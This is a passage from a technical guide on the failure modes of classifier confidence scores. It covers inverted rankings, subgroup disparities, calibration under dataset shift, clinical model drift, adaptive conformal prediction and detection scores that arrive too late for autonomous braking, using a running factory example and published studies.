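*Knowing When Not to Answer*, a 2026 paper, calls a score rank-calibrated if outputs in any range of confidence have at least as high an expected loss as outputs above that range. This condition prevents the reversal, so a stricter threshold can't raise the risk among accepted outputs. It concerns only the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated score can meet it.

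A risk–coverage curve shows whether more confident outputs are wrong less often in practice. It plots the error rate among the most confident 10% of outputs, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Researchers call the share kept "coverage", which is different from diagnostic coverage. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, show the curve for a small network on CIFAR-10. The network was wrong on about 5% of all images but only 0.5% of the 80% it was most confident about. If the score were inverted, the error rate would rise as coverage fell.

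Part of the curve can rise in this way even if the AUROC is acceptable. Suppose 1,000 of the factory's accepted parts score 0.999, including 50 of the 90 accepted errors from the original example. The AUROC is 0.80, which just meets the design intent, and the gate at 0.95 works as before. But an engineer who raised the threshold to 0.995 for a critical component would increase the error rate among accepted parts from 1% to 5%.

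A summary of the whole curve can also be misleading. Galil and colleagues compare two image models. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate and had the lower average error over the curve, but no threshold could bring its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it kept less than half of the images. An engineer who needs 95% accuracy should therefore choose ViT-B/32-SAM, but would discover this only by looking at the relevant part of the curve.

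### Inversion within a subgroup

In the original example, the night shift had 500 parts scored 0.99, and 50 of them were wrong. Suppose another 100 night-shift parts score 0.70, and only 5 of them are wrong. The night shift's AUROC is then 0.46, and the reviewers catch 5 of its 55 errors. The whole factory still has an AUROC of 0.85 and a diagnostic coverage of 77%.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in trained models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. Selective classification means acting on confident outputs and deferring the rest. They used five datasets in which a classifier can learn a misleading shortcut. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lung also have a chest tube, the usual treatment. A network can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients may not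 have a diagnosis yet, so they most need the network to be right.

Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On CelebA, where the classifier predicts hair colour from photographs of faces and gender is the shortcut, it lowered accuracy for the worst group, meaning the one that already had the lowest accuracy. On three other datasets, the effect on the worst group was mixed. On the fifth, a set of sentence pairs, deferring half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

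Jones and colleagues explain this with a margin $M$, which equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they measure confidence as half the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so a softmax score of 0.5 becomes zero. At a threshold $\tau$, the accuracy among accepted outputs is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Take two groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at +1 and the other at −0.5.

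| Threshold on the softmax score | Accuracy, group centred at +1 | Accuracy, group centred at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (accept everything) | 84% | 31% |
| 0.88 | 96% | 18% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 9% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, a group's accuracy rises with the threshold if it starts at 50% or above and falls if it starts below. A two-class model can start below 50% on a group when the shortcut points to the wrong answer. In such a group, the stronger the shortcut is in an image, the more confident the model becomes and the more likely it is to be wrong. Accuracy that starts above 50% can still fall, because real curves can be lopsided. In two of the datasets with mixed results, the worst group started above 50%, and its accuracy first rose and then fell as the threshold went up.

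One remedy is to train the model to reduce the loss of the group with the highest loss, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation. For models trained this way, raising the threshold consistently improved the worst group's accuracy. But developers need to know which group each training example belongs to, and they often don't.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for science questions grouped by difficulty. Violations of the risk limit fell from 9–11% to zero, but the share of questions the model answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with one shared threshold. This approach relies on scores that rank outputs correctly within each group. On the night shift, where the scores are inverted, a stricter threshold makes the accepted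 labels worse, so the only safe setting is to defer every part. That would add 500 reviews a day, but the reviewers have room for only 200.

Deferral can also widen the gap between groups even when confidence is not inverted. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models are often less certain about groups with few training examples, so those groups benefit less.

### Unfamiliar inputs that look too familiar

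Some systems add a detector for inputs unlike the training data. One kind uses a generative model to estimate how likely an image is, and rejects images with low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that such a detector can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a more likely image.

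A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers, so every label it gives them is wrong. A wrapper that used the generative model's likelihood as a confidence score would tend to rank these wrong labels above correct ones. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. A detector can therefore pass a test on one unfamiliar dataset and rank inputs in the wrong order on another.

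In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the most likely inputs are not the typical ones. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60. Anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect a different coin. Their proposed test therefore compares an input's likelihood with the usual range for the training data and can reject it for being too likely. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

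### Chest X-rays at three sites

A score that ranks disease well may still rank errors poorly. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured both rankings in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on new patients from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions, one for each labelled finding on 25,554 X-rays.

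At Stanford, one network's sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) was 0.008, down from 0.424 at NIH. It flagged only one of the 121 X-rays that showed oedema. Its AUROC for oedema was still 0.83, meaning that an X-ray with oedema scored above one without it 83% of the time. The problem was that the threshold from NIH was far too high for Stanford, which is a fault under the guideword Late.

Failure-detection AUROC, by contrast, measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues measured confidence as the margin, the distance between the network's score and the threshold in either direction. In Hanoi, the same network ranked disease very well, with an average AUROC of 0.89 over ten findings. But more than half of the findings it flagged were false alarms, and the margin separated correct flags from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69.

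The researchers also tested whether explanations could reveal errors. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision, and a doctor might distrust a decision based on areas outside the chest. The researchers therefore calculated how concentrated the highlighted evidence was on the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. The table shows the failure-detection AUROCs for the same network's flags, with the last row based on up to 500 X-rays per site.

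| Score | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Concentration on the chest (Grad-CAM maps) | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Concentration on the chest (LIME maps) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

When Chapagai and colleagues combined the signals using NIH data, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so map concentration received a small negative weight. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. The combined detector therefore used concentration in the wrong direction there, and its AUROC was 0.023 lower than without it. Refitting the weights on Hanoi data corrected the direction but brought no clear improvement.

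The effect on the accepted flags was small. In Hanoi, keeping the half of the flags with the largest margins cut the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%. At NIH, selecting by concentration raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

The reversal probably came more from the mix of findings than from a change in how the network worked. Within individual findings, the typical AUROC was close to 0.5 at both NIH and Hanoi. The labels also differed, since NIH's came from written reports and contain mistakes, while five radiologists agreed on Hanoi's labels. But a detector that applies one rule to all findings would fail in either case, and a hospital can't know its mix of findings and errors in advance.

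For findings the network did not flag, the concentration score was strongly inverted at every site, with an AUROC between 0.22 and 0.35. A missed disease often leaves concentrated evidence that falls just short of the threshold, while a healthy chest leaves little. The inversion was consistent, so a detector could reverse the score, but the margin already contained much of the same information. The margin was the best single score for flags in five of the six combinations of network and site. Two repeated predictions, one on a mirrored X-ray, did about as well in the sixth.

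### Why rescaling rarely repairs an inverted score

Applying a strictly increasing function to a confidence score keeps the outputs in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged and can't repair an inversion. Temperature scaling with two classes is one example.

Isotonic regression, another common calibration method, fits the best curve that never goes down. On the inverted factory data, it would give every part a score of 0.961, which is perfectly calibrated but useless to the gate. A team that checked only calibration would think the problem was solved.

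Replacing each score with the observed accuracy would put the two groups in the right order, because 0.99 would become 0.958 and 0.70 would become 0.991. But the 381 errors would still be among 9,000 parts with the same score, so if the reviewers checked 1,200 of those parts, they would catch about 51 errors. Reversing the scale has the same limit, and if only the night shift's scores are inverted, reversing every score would also put the other parts in the wrong order.

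With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order, because it also changes how much the less likely classes count. Here are two images with logits for pedestrian, cyclist and traffic sign:

| | Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3, 2, −7 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Image B | 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

In image A, "pedestrian" has one strong competing label, and in image B it has two weaker ones. Raising the temperature gives the weaker labels more weight, so the confidence for image B drops below that for image A. This improves the ranking if "pedestrian" is correct for A and wrong for B, and worsens it if the reverse is true.

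Galil and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 523 image classifiers and found that it usually improved AUROC. The models that improved tended to need a temperature below 1, which raises confidence, while those that needed a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. Overconfidence, the failure listed under More, calls for a temperature above 1, so its standard correction is the one most likely to worsen the ranking.

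A different formula for the score can do more. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) found that for 58 of 84 image classifiers, a score recalculated from the existing logits ranked errors considerably better than the softmax maximum did. The paper calls an estimator "broken" if it performs worse than the model's accuracy would suggest, so a broken score is not necessarily inverted. If the cause is a shortcut in the training data, the developers will probably need to retrain the model.

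### Testing for inversion

A team should report the AUROC for each important subgroup with an interval. If a score is uninformative in 20 subgroups, about half will show an AUROC below 0.5 by chance. Cacioli found that all 14 models with acceptable confidence overall had an AUROC below 0.55 on at least one kind of task. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.47 on 60 attention questions. Those 60 questions probably include only a handful of errors, so the result is a reason to test further but does not establish an inversion.

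The factory has the same difficulty. Bench-testing all 600 night-shift parts from one night would give a 95% interval for the AUROC of about 0.42 to 0.50, so the team would need several nights of data to be sure the AUROC is below 0.5. The sample must include accepted parts as well as deferred ones, however many deferred parts there are, because the test compares the two groups.

The team should also check the reference labels of the most confident errors, because faulty labels can make a good score look inverted. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used a model to detect problems such as deception and bias in other models' answers. When the model confidently disagreed with the reference labels, the labels were sometimes faulty, which exposed defects in three benchmarks.

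AUROC has other weaknesses. It treats every error alike, so a mislabelled brake component counts no more than a mislabelled trim panel. An overall AUROC also mixes comparisons within subgroups with comparisons between them. The concentration score in Hanoi had an AUROC of 0.62 over all flags but typically only 0.53 within a single finding. Much of its apparent performance therefore came from differences between findings.

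The alternative that Jaeger and colleagues prefer, the average error rate over the risk–coverage curve, has a flaw too. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a later paper with Jaeger among its authors, found that this average gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. Among 10,000 outputs, an error at the top of the ranking adds about 14 times as much as one in the middle. They propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all outputs, which reduces the ratio to two. With an error rate $e$, the new average is

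$$e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \frac{e^2}{2}$$

For the factory, it is 0.6% as intended and 2.1% when inverted. Random deferral would give 1.95%, so the inverted score is worse than no score. The new measure substantially changed the order of 13 confidence methods on five of six datasets, which matters to anyone who chooses a method from published rankings.

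## Late: confidence that is out of date or arrives too late

The guideword Late covers two different faults. In one, the engineers fitted the calibration or the threshold to conditions that no longer hold, so every score arrives on time but is out of date. In the other, the score is eventually right but rises above the threshold too late for the system to act safely. The two faults need separate rows in the worksheet because they need different fixes, such as a fresh calibration for the first and a faster computer for the second.

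If the factory's error rate among parts scored 0.99 rises from 1% to 3%, the line accepts 270 wrong labels a day instead of 90, and the extra 180 a day add up until somebody notices.

| Days before anyone notices | Extra wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 180 |
| 7 | 1,260 |
| 30 | 5,400 |
| 90 | 16,200 |

The last row is included because the factory's design intent allows the latest calibration check to be up to three months old. Correcting the wrong labels afterwards is also slow. After one week they are scattered among 63,000 parts, and reviewers who can check 200 extra parts a day would need 315 days to recheck all the accepted parts.

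### How conditions change

The overall error rate can rise when the mix of inputs changes, even if the classifier does no worse on any one kind of input. In the original example, the night shift supplied 500 of the 9,000 accepted parts, and 10% of the labels on those parts were wrong, compared with about 0.5% for the day shift. If the night shift supplied 2,400 of the 9,000 instead, the overall error rate would be 3%. Researchers call a change in the inputs covariate shift, a term that also covers inputs that are new to the classifier, such as parts with a different surface finish.

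The class frequencies can change too. Suppose the share of defective parts rises from 2% to 6%, but sound parts and defective parts each look the same as before. The correct probability that a part is sound then follows from its odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

where $p$ is the old probability, $\pi$ is the old share of sound parts, and the marks indicate the new values. The odds that a random part is sound fall from 49 to 1 to about 15.7 to 1. A part labelled "sound" with a confidence of 0.99 had odds of 99 to 1, and these fall to about 32 to 1, a probability of 0.97. The error rate for that label has tripled although the classifier and the photographs' quality are the same. For the label "defective", the same change raises the correct probability from 0.99 to 0.997. One event has therefore caused overconfidence on one label and slight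 underconfidence on the other, and a team that pools the two may see only part of the problem.

Finally, the relation between input and label can change, which researchers call concept drift. If the factory tightens its standard so that a scratch now counts as a defect, the photographs and scores stay the same, but the correct labels change.

A changed base rate is the easiest of these to repair. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 paper on heart complications of Kawasaki disease in children, reports rates of 2.4% in patients from Suzhou and 9.7% in patients from Fuzhou. The model's predicted risks didn't fit both groups, and the researchers corrected this by adjusting only the intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If only the base rate differed, a risk of 20% in Fuzhou would correspond to about 5% in Suzhou.

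When the relation between input and outcome changes, a simple correction to the existing model can sometimes be enough. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined Polish intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020 and found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between a patient's characteristics and death differed between the earlier and later years. A model built on the earlier data still ranked the later patients well, and its main error was in the overall level of its predictions, because the individual changes had partly cancelled out. A team should therefore test whether a simple correction is enough before retraining the model.

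### Calibration on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well temperature scaling and other methods work when new data no longer resemble the calibration set. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. For a model that predicts clicks on adverts, they replaced a growing share of the category codes with random ones. The table shows the median and 75th-percentile ECE across these shifts.

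| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, 75th percentile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advert clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Advert clicks, 75th percentile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, temperature scaling still gave better calibration than no correction, but its benefit shrank as the distortion grew. At the 25th percentile on CIFAR-10, its ECE was lower than the ensemble's (0.022 against 0.031), so an engineer who tested only mild distortions would have picked the method that did worse under stronger ones. On advert clicks, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues recommend ensembles, which did best on most measures, but on the advert data an ensemble was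 no better calibrated by ECE than a single uncorrected model.

More recent tests use newer models and, in some cases, real changes instead of simulated ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts caused by, for example, a new scanner, a different staining method or another region. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated after the shift than models trained from scratch.

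For single models, the best remedy was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, at about a tenth of its size. Presumably no answer fits these pictures, so they push the fitted temperature up. The resulting lower confidence often worsened calibration on ordinary data. For ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse, and it was better to calibrate each member without them before averaging.

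A correction fitted on clean data can also do harm, as it did for EVA on badly corrupted images. Hekler and colleagues found the same for ConvNeXt on ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. At the middle of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. The models pretrained on such pictures had an ECE of 0.400, and temperature scaling fitted on clear images left it at 0.403. A Gaussian process output layer roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

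They also ranked the 16 models by calibration on clear images and again under cloud. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and values around 0 mean unrelated ones. A published calibration figure for clean data would therefore have been almost no help to a buyer choosing a model for bad weather.

Methods designed for shifted inputs improve calibration, but not yet enough for a gate. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reduced the ECE of a small digit classifier on photographs of house numbers from 61.9% to 21.5%, while one competing method reduced it only to 52.4%.

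### Drift in clinical models

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The scores estimate a patient's risk, so AUROC here measures how well they rank patients, not how well they rank errors.

Kopanitsa measured calibration by fitting a line between predicted and observed risk, both as the logarithm of the odds. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 mean the two risks agree. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

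| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Slope: validation, first 6 months, later | Wait for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

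In systems A and B, the slope had clearly dropped within six months while the AUROC had barely moved, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. System A's intercept had also fallen to −0.36 in the later period. If the slope and intercept come from the same line, a predicted risk of 80% now corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% to about 8%. System D fits this pattern less well because its AUROC also fell early.

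The loss of calibration was much more closely associated with missing inputs and data delays than with changes in patient demographics. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when system A or B made its prediction. This evidence comes from one organisation and at most 96 monthly data points, and many things in a hospital change together over two years.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), a longer but retrospective study, Davis, Dorn and colleagues trained models on surgery at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 and ran them on 1.57 million later operations, up to 2023. An alarm triggered a correction whenever calibration got significantly worse. Over the ten years, the model for deaths needed two corrections, the one for pneumonia four, and the one for readmissions six. All three needed at least one in 2014, the first year after training. The readmission model needed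 two in 2014 and two in 2020, when the pandemic began, but none in 2015 or 2016, so an annual schedule would have been too slow in some years and unnecessary in others.

### How long detection takes

The factory's reviewers can check 200 accepted parts a day. At the new error rate of 3%, they would expect six errors a day but would often find fewer by chance, so one day's sample is too small for a reliable alarm. Suppose the team pools three days and raises the alarm when the whole 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is above the 1.3% limit. With 600 parts, that takes at least 14 errors. The alarm would be raised in 86% of three-day periods if the error rate were 3%, and in about 0.4% if it were 1%, which is roughly one false alarm every two years.

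This assumes that the reviewers learn the true answer immediately. If the bench tests have a two-week queue, the alarm can't sound before day 17. By then the line has accepted 3,060 extra wrong labels. More sampling hardly helps, because most of the delay is in the queue. Moving the sampled parts to the front of the queue would help more.

Kopanitsa's systems show that such waits are normal in medicine, and some are unavoidable. For example, nobody can know whether a patient will have an adverse outcome within 30 days until one occurs or the 30 days pass.

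### Monitors that don't wait for the answer

True answers take time to arrive, so engineers look for signs of drift that are available immediately. The model's own confidence is the easiest to monitor, but in the earlier example of overconfidence, the factory's average confidence stayed at 96.1% when the error rate tripled.

Lehmann and colleagues tested whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones as the images got worse. Deferring the least confident 10% improved accuracy on the rest when the images were clear, but that gain fell to about zero under heavy corruption. They conclude that a system cannot detect such a shift from the model's own confidence.

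That conclusion goes a little too far. Their figures imply that average confidence fell from about 0.84 to roughly 0.7 under medium cloud, so an alarm on the average would probably have sounded. But the drop in confidence would have badly understated the problem, because accuracy had fallen by 50 points.

They also suggest why confidence stays too high. The models pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures convert an image into internal features that change little when cloud or noise is added, so the final layer, which computes the confidence, receives nearly the same input. On average, for 14% of the test images, these models' features moved more than usual and their answer was wrong with a confidence above 0.9. For models pretrained on everyday photographs, the figure was 6%. The evidence is a correlation, and one model, Panopticon, had stable features without being especially overconfident.

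A model can become more confident when a measurement is corrupted. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the networks became more certain, so their uncertainty scores identified the corrupted records worse than chance. We would expect this from the proof by Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks can be very confident far from their training data. Real but unfamiliar groups of patients, such as those with epilepsy, were also hard to detect, except for newborns, whose measurements differ the most.

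A monitor can instead measure how far recent inputs are from the training data. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes one for a traffic-sign classifier. The engineers take the network's internal features for a batch of 50 images and calculate their statistical distance from those of the training images. They repeat this for 1,500 batches with various amounts of simulated blur and fog, then fit a curve that converts distance into an expected error rate. In operation, the monitor needs only the distance to estimate the error rate.

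Ten batches of traffic signs scored between 0 and 0.11 on this scale, and ten batches of house numbers scored between 0.88 and 1. The result was less clear for a person detector, where street scenes from another dataset scored about 0.44, because a detector may still find people well in an unfamiliar street. Distance shows only that the inputs have changed, so someone still has to check whether the answers have got worse.

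Missing and delayed inputs are even simpler to count, and Kopanitsa found that they increased before or along with the loss of calibration. None of these monitors would detect the factory's new rule about scratches, because the inputs and the scores are the same as before. The only protection against that kind of change is a procedure that requires whoever changes the standard to tell the people responsible for the classifier.

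### Recalibration, expiry and rollback

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, a 2026 paper on intensive care, proposes that the hospital check the slope, the intercept and the ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter. If any of them falls outside a set tolerance, the hospital's own data team would refit a simple correction on top of the unchanged model. For the initial correction at a new hospital, the paper suggests using 6 to 12 months of local admissions.

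A window that long can hide a sudden change. If the factory's error rate went from 1% to 3% a month ago, the average over the past twelve months is still only 1.2%, within the 1.3% limit. A short window reflects the change sooner but contains fewer errors to count. Adwin, the detector that Davis and colleagues used, chooses the window from the data. When recent results differ from older ones by more than chance would explain, it drops the older ones.

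The correction procedure was designed to make the smallest change that the data justified, whether that meant keeping the model as it was, shifting the intercept, adjusting the slope as well, or fitting a flexible curve. Even so, correcting the model for the whole population sometimes narrowed the gaps between patient groups and sometimes widened them, so a team should repeat its subgroup tests after every recalibration.

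Recalibration may also leave the system's behaviour unchanged. Correcting the factory's 0.99 to 0.97 makes the score accurate, but 0.97 is still above the threshold of 0.95, so the line keeps accepting 270 wrong labels a day. A threshold above 0.97 would send all 9,000 parts to reviewers who can handle 1,200. The team therefore needs to agree before the alarm sounds on how to respond to it, such as by slowing the line or holding certain parts.

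An expiry date limits how long the system may rely on a calibration that nobody has checked. The team can calculate it from the damage it will accept. If the factory can tolerate 2,000 extra wrong labels from one episode, at 180 a day it has 11 days from the start of the drift to the response. Three days of sampling and a two-week test queue take longer than that. With a two-day queue, the team detects the drift after five days and 900 extra wrong labels, which leaves six days to respond. A drift twice as large would reach the limit in half the time, so the team should base the date on the worst change it considers plausible.

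A calibration should expire immediately after events such as a new supplier, lamp or camera, a change of standard, or any new version of the model. Expiry must also lead to a definite action. But if the gate treated every score with an expired calibration as missing, all 10,000 parts would go to the reviewers under the design intent, and somebody would soon switch the rule off.

Fraunhofer IESE lists rollback to an earlier version as a possible response, along with retraining and adjusting parameters. Rollback works if the new version caused the problem, and it is fast if the factory has kept the old model with its threshold and temperature. If the parts have changed, rollback doesn't help, because the old version's calibration is even older.

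### What adaptive conformal prediction guarantees

The promise of conformal prediction, that its set of labels will contain the right one with a chosen probability, normally holds only if new cases resemble the calibration data. Adaptive versions drop that condition and correct themselves from the results. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the factory will accept, such as 1%, and let $\alpha_t$ be the setting used for case $t$. After each case the method applies

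$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right label and 0 if it didn't, and $\gamma$ is a small step such as 0.01. A miss lowers the setting, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it slightly.

Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

The setting stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the setting rises again; if it exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the setting falls. The right-hand side is therefore at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$ in absolute value. With a step of 0.01 and 10,000 cases, the miss rate is within about one percentage point of the target. The bound requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds under any kind of drift.

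However, the guarantee is only an average over time. The method can miss the true label far too often for a week after a change and make up for it later with very large sets. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the night shift separately. A useless method that returned every label 99 times out of 100 and an empty set once would still satisfy the guarantee.

The guarantee also doesn't hold separately for the cases that a gate acts on. Suppose the line accepts a part when the set contains one label and sends it to a reviewer when the set contains both. A miss rate of 1% means 100 wrong sets in 10,000 parts, and a set with both labels can't be wrong. If 9,000 parts get a single label, up to 1.1% of those labels are wrong. If drift has made the sets larger and only 2,000 parts get a single label, up to 5% of those labels could be wrong while the guarantee still holds.

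The update needs the true answer for every case quickly. With 10,000 parts a day and a two-week test queue, the line would make 140,000 decisions before the first correction. The factory can update from a random sample, but then the mathematics applies only to the sampled parts. It can't use only the parts that reviewers already see, because those have low scores.

### Confidence that rises too late

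In a moving vehicle, the deadline for a confident answer is a distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, studied a car that approaches a stop sign. They work at NIST, the US standards institute, and calculate the stopping distance in metres as

$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

where $s$ is the speed in kilometres per hour, $r$ is the reaction time in seconds and $f$ is the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles per hour (48 km/h), with one second to react on a dry road, it comes to just under 26 metres. They used 25.55 metres in the simulations.

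Vassilev and colleagues ran five object detectors on the same simulated camera images, set any confidence below 0.20 to zero, and averaged the five results. They required this average to reach 0.75 before the car came within the stopping distance, and to stay at or above that level. The first set of simulations covered 972 combinations of weather, sun position and objects that hid part of the sign. In many of them, the average passed 0.75 early enough. The table shows some of the simulations they identified as failures and one test in a real car.

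| Test | Stopping distance | Average confidence at that point | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: ambulance hides part of the sign, clear day | 25.55 m | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Simulation: same ambulance, heavy rain by day | 25.55 m | about 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Simulation: same ambulance, heavy rain at night | 25.55 m | close to 0 | about 12.5 m |
| Real car at 25 mph: person in front of the sign | about 19 m | about 0 | 13 m |

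In the daytime rain, the score arrived 14 metres late, which is about one second at that speed. Even with no reaction time, the formula gives a braking distance of 12.4 metres, so the car would have run past the sign.

The result is probably worse than it looks in the table. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance for the rainy runs, but in their own example the car needs 50.7 metres on a wet road, which would make the score almost three seconds late. The formula's braking term is also close to the physical limit of the tyres, although they describe the formula as giving a comfortable stop.

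The figure of 0.05 comes from a single run, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 972 failed. It is also an average taken after small values were set to zero, so one detector may have reported 0.25 while the other four counted as zero. The same ambulance delayed the score almost as much on a clear day, so the rain was not the main cause.

A low score may be accurate while an ambulance hides the sign. Recalibration wouldn't help, because the camera image contains little information about the sign. The danger comes from software that uses the score and treats the absence of a confident detection as a clear road. That software could instead slow the car when the view is blocked. By the same formula, a car that recognises the sign at 11.5 metres can stop in time from about 17 mph on a dry road and 12 mph on a wet one.

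To test for this fault, a team should record the distance at which the score rises above the threshold and stays there on each approach, subtract the stopping distance for that speed and road surface, and examine the worst approaches in each condition. A calibration test that pools all the images won't find the problem, because it ignores when each image was taken.

The score also has to stay high. In a second real test, at 10 mph, the average score passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, well before the 6 metres the car needed. At about 10 metres it dropped from 0.85 to 0.15, and it recovered only at 7 metres. The system using the score could ignore such dips, or require several high scores in a row before accepting a detection. But waiting for five in a row at ten images a second adds 0.4 seconds, or more than 5 metres at 30 mph, so a rule that steadies the score can also make it late.

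On the factory line, the deadline is when the part reaches the gate. Suppose the labels arrive on time but each score arrives one part late, and the gate applies it to the next part. If consecutive parts are unrelated, the gate is choosing parts at random, and the reviewers catch about 39 of the 390 errors instead of 300. Every score is still valid and perfectly calibrated for the part it came from. The gate could detect the mismatch by checking the part number that the design intent requires on each score.

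## No: confidence that is missing, constant or meaningless

Suppose the factory's scoring software crashes while the classifier keeps running. The gate now receives 10,000 labels a day and no scores. If the gate treats a missing score as a pass, the line accepts all 390 errors instead of 90. If it treats a missing score as a deferral, all 10,000 parts go to reviewers, who can check only 1,200 a day, so 8,800 are left unchecked each day.

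The guideword No also covers scores that arrive but carry no information about whether the label is correct.

| What the gate receives | Example of a cause |
|---|---|
| No value | The company that supplies the model stops providing the score |
| A default or old value | An error handler fills in 0.0, or a buffer repeats the last score |
| A score that hardly varies | A language model states 95% or more for almost every answer |
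| A score for a different event | The number is the probability that a box contains a face, but the gate treats it as the probability that the face belongs to the right person |

### Scores that stop arriving

Some systems built on language models calculate confidence from token probabilities, which the model assigns to each piece of text it generates. Google added these probabilities to its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications.

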